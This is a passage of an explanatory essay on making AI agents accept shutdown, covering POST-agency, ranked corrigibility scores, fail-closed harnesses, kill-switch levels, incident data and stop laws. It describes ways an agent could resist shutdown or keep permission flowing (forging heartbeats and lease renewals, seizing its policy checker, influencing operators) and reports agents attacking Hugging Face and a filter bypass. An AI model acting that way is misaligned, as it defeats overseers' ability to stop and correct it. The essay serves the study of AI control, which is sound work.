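Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes a third line of defence in case developers fail both to make agents that do what people want and to make them reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Thornley wants agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is one possible course of the agent's life up to its shutdown. The invoice agent would prefer a run that pays more invoices to an equally long run that pays fewer, but would have no preference between a short run and a long one.

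Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. You might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. Scoring each flavour can't represent this pattern, because pistachio's score would have to equal both mint's score and the higher score of mint with chocolate chips. Such preferences are called *incomplete*. Thornley's theorem about the shutdown button assumes complete preferences, so it doesn't apply to these agents.

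Utility indifference requires the two outcomes to have exactly equal utility, so the agent would prefer one if it included even one more processed invoice. A POST-agent has no preference between runs of different lengths, however much better or worse one of them becomes.

Real agents rarely choose the length of a run directly, but they choose actions that change how likely each length is. For example, interfering with the stop might take the time of one payment and reduce the chance of a stop at invoice 83 from 50% to 10%. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, leads the agent to add up an option's value for each possible length and ignore the probabilities of those lengths.

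| | Paid if stopped early | Paid if not stopped | Average, with probabilities | Thornley's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the stop alone | 82 | 200 | 141 | 282 |
| Interfere | 81 | 199 | 187.2 | 280 |

An agent that maximises the average interferes. A POST-agent doesn't, because it sees only the cost.

The protection therefore depends on interference using up some of the agent's resources. If it used none, both sums would be 282 and the rule would not forbid interference. The rule also gives the agent no reason to spend resources repairing a broken stop button, since repairs only change the probabilities. Thornley deliberately omits a duty to repair the button and concentrates on shutdown.

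Another worry is that agents with incomplete preferences can make a series of trades that leaves them paying for something they could have had for free, and that they might complete their preferences to avoid this. Thornley answers that an agent can instead avoid such trades by making a plan and sticking to it.

The training method places an agent in the same situation many times and reduces its reward for repeating a run length it has already chosen. In each round, the reward for collecting a coin of value *c* is

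*λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m*

Here *i* is the round number, *a* is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most it could collect in a run of this length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, repeating the first choice in the second round multiplies the reward by about 0.95, while switching multiplies it by about 1.05. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't deliberately alternate. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and then collect as much as it can.

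Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that simple agents learned this in a gridworld. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural-network agents on 976 gridworlds, each with a button that delays shutdown, and tested them on 200 others. The neutrality score measured how evenly an agent divided its choices between run lengths, and the usefulness score measured the share of available coins it collected in a run of the chosen length.

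| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Trained with A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

With two lengths, an agent that chose one of them almost four times in five would score about 0.75 on neutrality, so the gridworld agents were still some way from an even split. They were 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained with an ordinary reward, possibly because random choice reduced overfitting. The language model's scores are less impressive than they look, because it only answered multiple-choice questions about coins and a button and had no command-line access to a program that could stop it.

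Thorstad's main objection is the loss of performance, or *safety tax*. The usefulness score compares an agent only with others that run for the same time, so it doesn't measure this loss. If pressing the delay button would let the agent collect a thousand more coins, an ordinary agent presses it, while a perfectly neutral one still presses it only half the time. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they would be better off not paying tax whether or not they are jailed, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

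The tax seems small for the invoice agent, whose operators decide how long it runs. It would be larger for a robot that has to recharge itself, because recharging takes time and mainly affects how long the robot keeps running. Ordinary software could handle such maintenance, much as a harness can renew a lease without calling the model.

A POST-agent might also create helpers that do resist shutdown. One response, from a discussion on the forum GreaterWrong, is that copies of the agent would be neutral too, and that making a capable agent without this property would probably require a new training process. This is reassuring only if the helpers are copies, because an invoice agent that can rent another company's model can get a helper with different preferences without training one.

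### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps complete preferences but splits the agent's score into five parts, in strict order of priority:

1. Waiting for a human's decision.
2. Preserving access to the off switch.
3. Telling the truth.
4. Avoiding large or irreversible side effects.
5. Doing the task.

The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for failing a higher-priority objective. Suppose waiting scores +1 and acting without permission scores −1, with a weight of 100, while the task can score between −10 and +10, with a weight of 1. An agent that acts without permission then scores 200 points lower on permission than if it had waited, and can gain at most 20 on the task.

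Nayebi separates the parts because of a proof that no single reward signal can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements throughout a certain class of environments. In these environments, the agent can rewrite its own reward, and some catastrophic states still earn a positive reward. With the ranked scores, an optimal agent in a one-step off-switch game always waits, tells the truth and leaves the switch available. A further theorem, for longer tasks and agents that create other agents, limits the probability of a violation if the agent has learned each score with little error and plans almost optimally.

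The one-step result is less surprising than it sounds, because the first score directly rewards waiting. The remaining difficulty is teaching an agent what counts as waiting, lying or a working switch in situations its training didn't cover. Nayebi accepts this and describes it as the ordinary machine-learning problem of data and generalisation. The warning about toasters still seems relevant, because an agent pursuing its task may find an action that the learned scores wrongly classify as harmless.

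An agent that always waits for approval also needs someone to answer it. The invoice run would require 200 approvals, and a person who clicks Allow every time adds no protection. Nayebi proves that obedience and benefit are logically independent, so a perfectly correctable agent can still do harm. The proof that people benefit assumes that the human refuses every proposal that looks worse than stopping.

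In its one-step version, the second score penalises any increase or decrease in the expected availability of the switch. Taken literally, this would discourage the agent from repairing a broken switch.

Nayebi also shows that if an attacker can modify the agent arbitrarily, no general procedure can determine whether the modified agent will ever violate the requirements, though it is still possible to check its behaviour over a limited number of steps. An enforced stop doesn't require this determination, because it doesn't depend on how the agent has been modified.

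### Should an agent accept every stop?

Most of these designs treat all resistance to shutdown as a failure. Thorstad argues that acceptable shutdown behaviour depends on the circumstances, and restates the problem as designing an agent that shuts down on request in a specified set of circumstances. For arguments about catastrophe, that set contains only situations where continuing would lead to catastrophe. An agent that refuses to abandon a maths quiz could still be safe in this sense. Thorstad also drops the rule against causing a shutdown request, since an agent about to do great harm should encourage people to stop it.

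Soares and colleagues ask what shutdown should mean for an agent halfway through constructing a building. Stopping all the heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby. If the agent has to take down what it has started, parts of the agent must keep running for days.

But somebody has to decide which circumstances apply. If the agent decides and misjudges harm, for example by mistaking a thief's account for a supplier's, it will also misjudge whether to stop. It is probably safer for the agent to accept every authorised stop, and for the circumstances to determine only how it stops, through closing routines that people have fixed in advance. The toddler in the car is then a reason to restrict who can press the switch, rather than to let the car ignore it.

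### What failing closed does to incentives

Theorists mostly study whether an agent will leave a working switch alone, while engineers mostly study whether the switch works, assuming the agent won't contest it. The answers to these questions affect each other. In the invoice example, if the switch fails at rate *f* when the person presses it, deferring is worth 6 − 4*f*. At *f* = 1 this equals 2, the value of paying without asking, so a switch that never works gives the agent no reason to defer.

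The same arithmetic shows which agents would maintain the switch. The table and the rest of this argument are inferences from the models, not published results.

| Design | Would the agent pay to avoid a stop? | Would it pay to repair a broken switch? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | Yes, if the stop threatens the goal | Only if the fault also halts its work |
| Utility indifference | No, except when managing the news | No |
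| Unsure of its goal and trusts the human | No | Yes, up to 4 points in the example |
| POST | No | No |
| Ranked scores, one-step version | No | No, because a repair counts as a change |

Only the agent in the off-switch game has its own incentive to repair a broken off switch, because it values the human's judgement and loses access to that judgement when the switch breaks.

Failing closed gives the agent with a fixed goal a reason too, but not an entirely good one. Suppose the agent's goal is to pay all 117 remaining invoices, and the policy checker would refuse 10 of them.

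| State of the checker | Paid if the harness fails open | Paid if it fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 107 | 107 |
| Broken | 117 | 0 |
| Under the agent's control | 117 | 117 |

Failing closed therefore removes the reward for breaking the checker. But the agent still gains 10 payments by taking control of the checker, and it now has an incentive to keep permission arriving.

Leases strengthen this interest. Paying the remaining 117 invoices at thirty seconds each takes 58.5 minutes, or 351 renewals of a ten-second lease. Suppose each renewal has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, and a failure ends the run. The agent then has about a 70% chance of finishing and would pay about 98.5 invoices on average, compared with all 117 if it could forge renewals.

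Some ways for an agent to keep receiving permission are welcome, such as reporting a fault early or proposing only payments that the rules allow, but others are dangerous, such as forging heartbeats, persuading an operator to relax the rules, or finding a route to the bank that needs no permission. In the closest published argument, Clark says that any standing human power to override an agent lowers the expected value of its goal if the agent regards that goal as settled. The agent may comply, remove or influence the people who hold the power, or make itself indispensable, depending on which sets its goal back least. Clark worries most about an override that formally exists but that nobody is ever in a position to use. Failing closed makes removal a large setback, which leaves compliance and influence.

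An agent that may repair its own checker can also rebuild it with weaker rules. Under a fail-closed harness, the agent can't act while the checker is down, so it has a reason to get the checker running again quickly. It is therefore safer for a company to apply the repair duty in the minimum form Soares and colleagues give, where the agent tells the programmers about the fault, than to have the agent fix it.

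The problem is different for an agent that is unsure of its goal, because it can infer from a human's decision to switch it off that its action was probably bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a bolt of lightning that switches the agent off, which gives it no information about its action. A halt caused by a crashed supervisor is like the lightning, so the agent can't infer from it that paying would be wrong.

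If the agent can't tell a refusal from a crash, however, silence is still informative. Suppose the checker is down 10% of the time and otherwise judges perfectly. With the earlier 40% chance that invoice 83 is fraudulent, permission fails to arrive for every fraudulent invoice and for a tenth of the genuine ones. Given silence, the chance that the payment is bad is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 87%. With these payoffs, the agent should accept the halt unless the checker is down more than two-thirds of the time. Besides wasting time, frequent false halts therefore weaken the agent's reason to respect a real one.

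Even if the agent knows that the checker has crashed, waiting is better than paying now as long as the delay reduces the payoff by less than 4. Paying now is worth 2, while a decision from a perfect judge after the checker recovers is worth 6, minus the loss from the delay. A harness that holds the payment for a later check preserves this reason to cooperate. If the harness cancels the payment for good, the agent chooses between 0 for waiting and 2 for paying, and only enforcement keeps it from paying.

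## Who may order a stop, and at what level of the system

Even an agent that would accept a stop keeps working if the person who sees the danger can't order one. A supplier might notice that the invoice agent is using the wrong bank account before the finance department does, but the supplier has no Stop button. If every supplier had one, a dishonest supplier could halt payments to its competitors.

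Escalators have both problems in a simple form. Anyone may press the stop button, and nobody needs training to see the danger, yet in the fatal accident near Boston in February 2026, nobody pressed it for more than twenty minutes. Perez reports that the transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicize its buttons, for fear that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider.

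An agent may obey a stop order from the wrong person, or someone who needs to stop it may have no way to do so. In one case that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed a display name to match the owner's. Signed stop orders are a remedy for this kind of impersonation. Perez also imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while only a child is at home, and the child can't stop it without an account. Perez proposes that agents controlling physical equipment have a manual control that anyone present can use without logging in.

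### Five levels

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from the Georgetown research centre CSET, distinguishes the levels at which somebody could intervene. It calls whoever has technical control of a level its *intervention owner*, who need not be the AI system's developer. The table applies this idea to the invoice agent. The speeds are rough estimates, except the figure from OpenAI's Control Room.

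| Level | Who controls it | How fast it could act | What else it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The company using the agent | Seconds, if the harness checks often | Nothing, or the company's other agents |
| Credentials | The company, or the service that issued them | Seconds to minutes, but longer if services keep accepting old tokens | Every program that shares the login |
| Network | The company's technicians, a cloud operator or an internet provider | Minutes, once somebody has found the right address | Other programs at that address |
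| Model service | The model's developer or a cloud host | Up to 35 seconds for a research job at OpenAI, perhaps hours for a public model | One account, or every customer |
| Chips and data centres | The data centre, the power company or, with special chips, their maker or a regulator | At once for someone at the plug, much longer if nobody knows which machines to cut | Every job on those machines |

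Each level has narrow and broad options. For example, a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Stops at the lower levels of the table aren't more thorough in every respect. Cutting the power doesn't cancel a payment already queued at the payment company and, as Perez notes, can corrupt the logs that would show which invoices the agent had paid.

The hardware level also has the least equipment in place. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests building a keep-alive signal into data-centre chips, so that a chip stops unless an authority sends it a message every minute. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* reports this idea and a warning from Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, who considers a local cut-off technically trivial but a global one almost impossible.

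Feldgoise and colleagues propose that officials ask several questions before ordering a stop, including where the incident comes from, which action would end it with the least disruption, who controls that action and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. Blocking an account may be enough when somebody is misusing a commercial model. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader stops at once, because nobody yet knows which narrow one would work.

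### Two stops in the summer of 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was the same model as Mythos 5, which was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders, but it had filters that diverted dangerous requests to a weaker model. Three days later, the US government issued an order barring foreign users, citing a demonstrated way around the safeguards, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone. A company running its invoice agent on Fable 5 would have lost the model through no fault of its own.

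Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding. Access returned in stages, ending with worldwide release on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the bypass. The stop worked, but it relied on export-control law, which was not written to halt a running AI system.

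The second stop, in July, needed no order. When OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face, the company's security team and its agents detected the intrusion and ended it without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could protect its systems on its own authority, but it had no control over the attacking agents, which could have gone on to another target. OpenAI had that control, but when the attack was stopped it had not connected the attack with its test.

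### What stopped harmful systems, and what was missing

Perez, a law professor, looked for a wider pattern in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified 1,400 incidents without seeing the other's answers. Perez excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, the stop usually came from an institution. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a halt in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut systems off in 34. A technical cut-off inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped it in the remaining 32.

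Perez also found that a stop would have been possible in principle in every incident that lacked one. The table gives the reason that none occurred, and its third column follows from Perez's other figures.

| Kind of system | No stop | Stop available but unused | Legal or institutional means missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only produces an output | 728 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 162 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
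| Agentic | 82 | 47 | 5 | 30 |
| All | 972 | 340 | 506 | 126 |

Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was legal or institutional in 92% of cases of economic harm, 90% of societal harm and 83% of informational harm, such as deepfakes. The figure was only 20% for physical harm and 14% for agentic systems. Perez's conclusion that agentic systems mostly lack the technical capacity to be stopped is right for the 35 agentic cases in which no stop existed. But in 47 other agentic cases, more than half of the total, somebody had a stop and didn't use it. That number may be too high, because Perez's rules classify many borderline cases as "unused".

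The data provide little evidence about agents that pay invoices, because Perez counts driverless cars and patrolling robots as agentic, and only six of the 30 cases with missing technology involved software agents. The labels for autonomy were also the least reliable, and Perez had not planned this breakdown in advance.

Databases of harms rarely include stops that quietly prevented a harm, and the coding excluded withdrawals made after the harm was complete. Both push the study's 80% figure upward. The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases in which the models agreed, five needed correcting. The legal finding depends heavily on a rule that harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms counts as a legal gap. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Someone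 who thinks the main obstacle is the lack of a reliable way to screen such content would classify many of those cases as technical.

### What the law requires

Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 14(4)(e) will require providers to let a human overseer interrupt the system so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The article doesn't define a safe state, and the Act doesn't specify what evidence the overseer needs or who may restart the system. No public authority may use this stop function. Article 26(5) requires a company using the system to suspend it if the company has reason to think the system presents a risk, but the company depends largely on the provider for the information to judge that.

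Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and corporate policies on AI and found binding stop provisions in seven:

| Law | Who can or must act | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Overseers and users of the system; authorities can take it off the market | A risk or a breach of the rules |
| South Korea, Intelligent Informatization Act | Any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown, which the operator must carry out unless it has good cause not to | Imminent harm to life or body |
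| South Korea, AI Act | The science minister can order a company to end a violation | After an investigation |
| Vietnam, AI law | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system; agencies can require suspension or recall | A serious incident |
| China, generative AI rules | Providers must stop illegal output; regulators can suspend the service | Illegal content, or a refusal to correct violations |
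| China, rules for human-like AI | Providers must limit or stop the service; regulators can order a stop | A major security threat, or a refusal to correct violations |
| California, AI Transparency Act | The provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours | The customer has disabled the labelling of AI content |

Only the EU law, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a running system. The Californian law provides for ending one customer's right to use a system, which keeps running for everyone else. None of the forty covers the servers an agent runs on, the chips or the power supply.

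The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress, would go further. It covers companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from an AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. They would have to be able to stop the model's output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. An appeal wouldn't suspend the order, and ignoring it could cost the company $20 million a day.

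The bill's covered incidents include ten deaths, $100 million in damage, sabotage of a shutdown, and an AI system pursuing a goal that its developer didn't intend, even if no damage results. But the bill excludes incidents in "structured testing", and it is unclear whether that exclusion still applies once an agent breaks out of a test. A company could argue that it covers the Hugging Face attack.

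The bill is not law. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026. Hall reports that it was still in committee in mid-September, and in November Feldgoise and colleagues still described such requirements as proposals.

California's September order doesn't require a switch either. *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline* (Mills, 2026) reports that state agencies had until 16 November to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms. A recommendation alone doesn't oblige developers to build them. The opening of *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security measures. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of large models to be able to shut them down completely. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he has now revived parts of that bill.

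### One authority or many

The main argument for a central authority is that an agent's parts belong to several companies, and no single company can stop them all. When the Conficker worm spread from 2008, antivirus firms, domain registries and service providers worked together voluntarily to contain it. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A government can also order a stop that a company would rather avoid. Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a switch, even one that is trivial to build, because shutting a system down costs them money and weakens their competitive position.

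But a central authority is far from the incident. It would need a working contact at every level and would depend largely on the developer's account of events. Its mistakes would affect everyone, as would an impostor who obtained its credentials. People nearer the incident can act sooner and more narrowly, as Hugging Face did, but each controls only one part of the system and may assume that somebody else will act. Spreading public authority across agencies has the same drawback. In South Korea, any central agency may request an emergency shutdown, so no particular agency is obliged to request one.

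It is probably better to let many people order narrow stops and only a few order broad ones. Refineries in California work somewhat like this. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond plant in 2012, the state began requiring refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit order one. At the invoice company, any employee could pause a single run, while a named security officer could revoke the agents' credentials and would have a duty to decide whether to do so when somebody asks. The developer or, in an emergency, the government would still decide whether to withdraw a model from every customer.

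### How much evidence is enough

In March 2019, aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on little evidence, within days of its second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. Waiting for proof would have meant flying passengers on an aircraft with a deadly design flaw. The case for ordering a stop on little evidence is stronger with AI, because the developer holds most of the evidence and profits from continued operation, and a capable agent may hide or alter the record of what it has done.

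The opposite risk is a broad stop ordered on weak evidence. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government replaced it with a similar order. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A low threshold for ordering a stop also makes it easier for a competitor or an attacker to get a system stopped with a false report.

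The right threshold depends on how much the stop costs, and the comparison of expected costs used for failing closed applies here too. Holding the remaining 117 invoices for an hour costs $58.50, at 50 cents each. If one bad payment loses $5,000, a 1.2% chance of preventing one justifies the pause, so a clerk's hunch is enough. Suppose that withdrawing a model from all its customers costs $10 million. The withdrawal would be justified if it had more than a 10% chance of preventing a $100 million loss, but not if it could only prevent one bad invoice payment.

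With a time limit on stop orders, officials can shut a system down on weak evidence but need stronger evidence to keep it down. Perez proposes that emergency orders state their reasons, set conditions for resumption, and expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such limit. If the Secretary doesn't answer a company's petition within five days, the petition counts as denied, and the company has to go to court while the shutdown continues.
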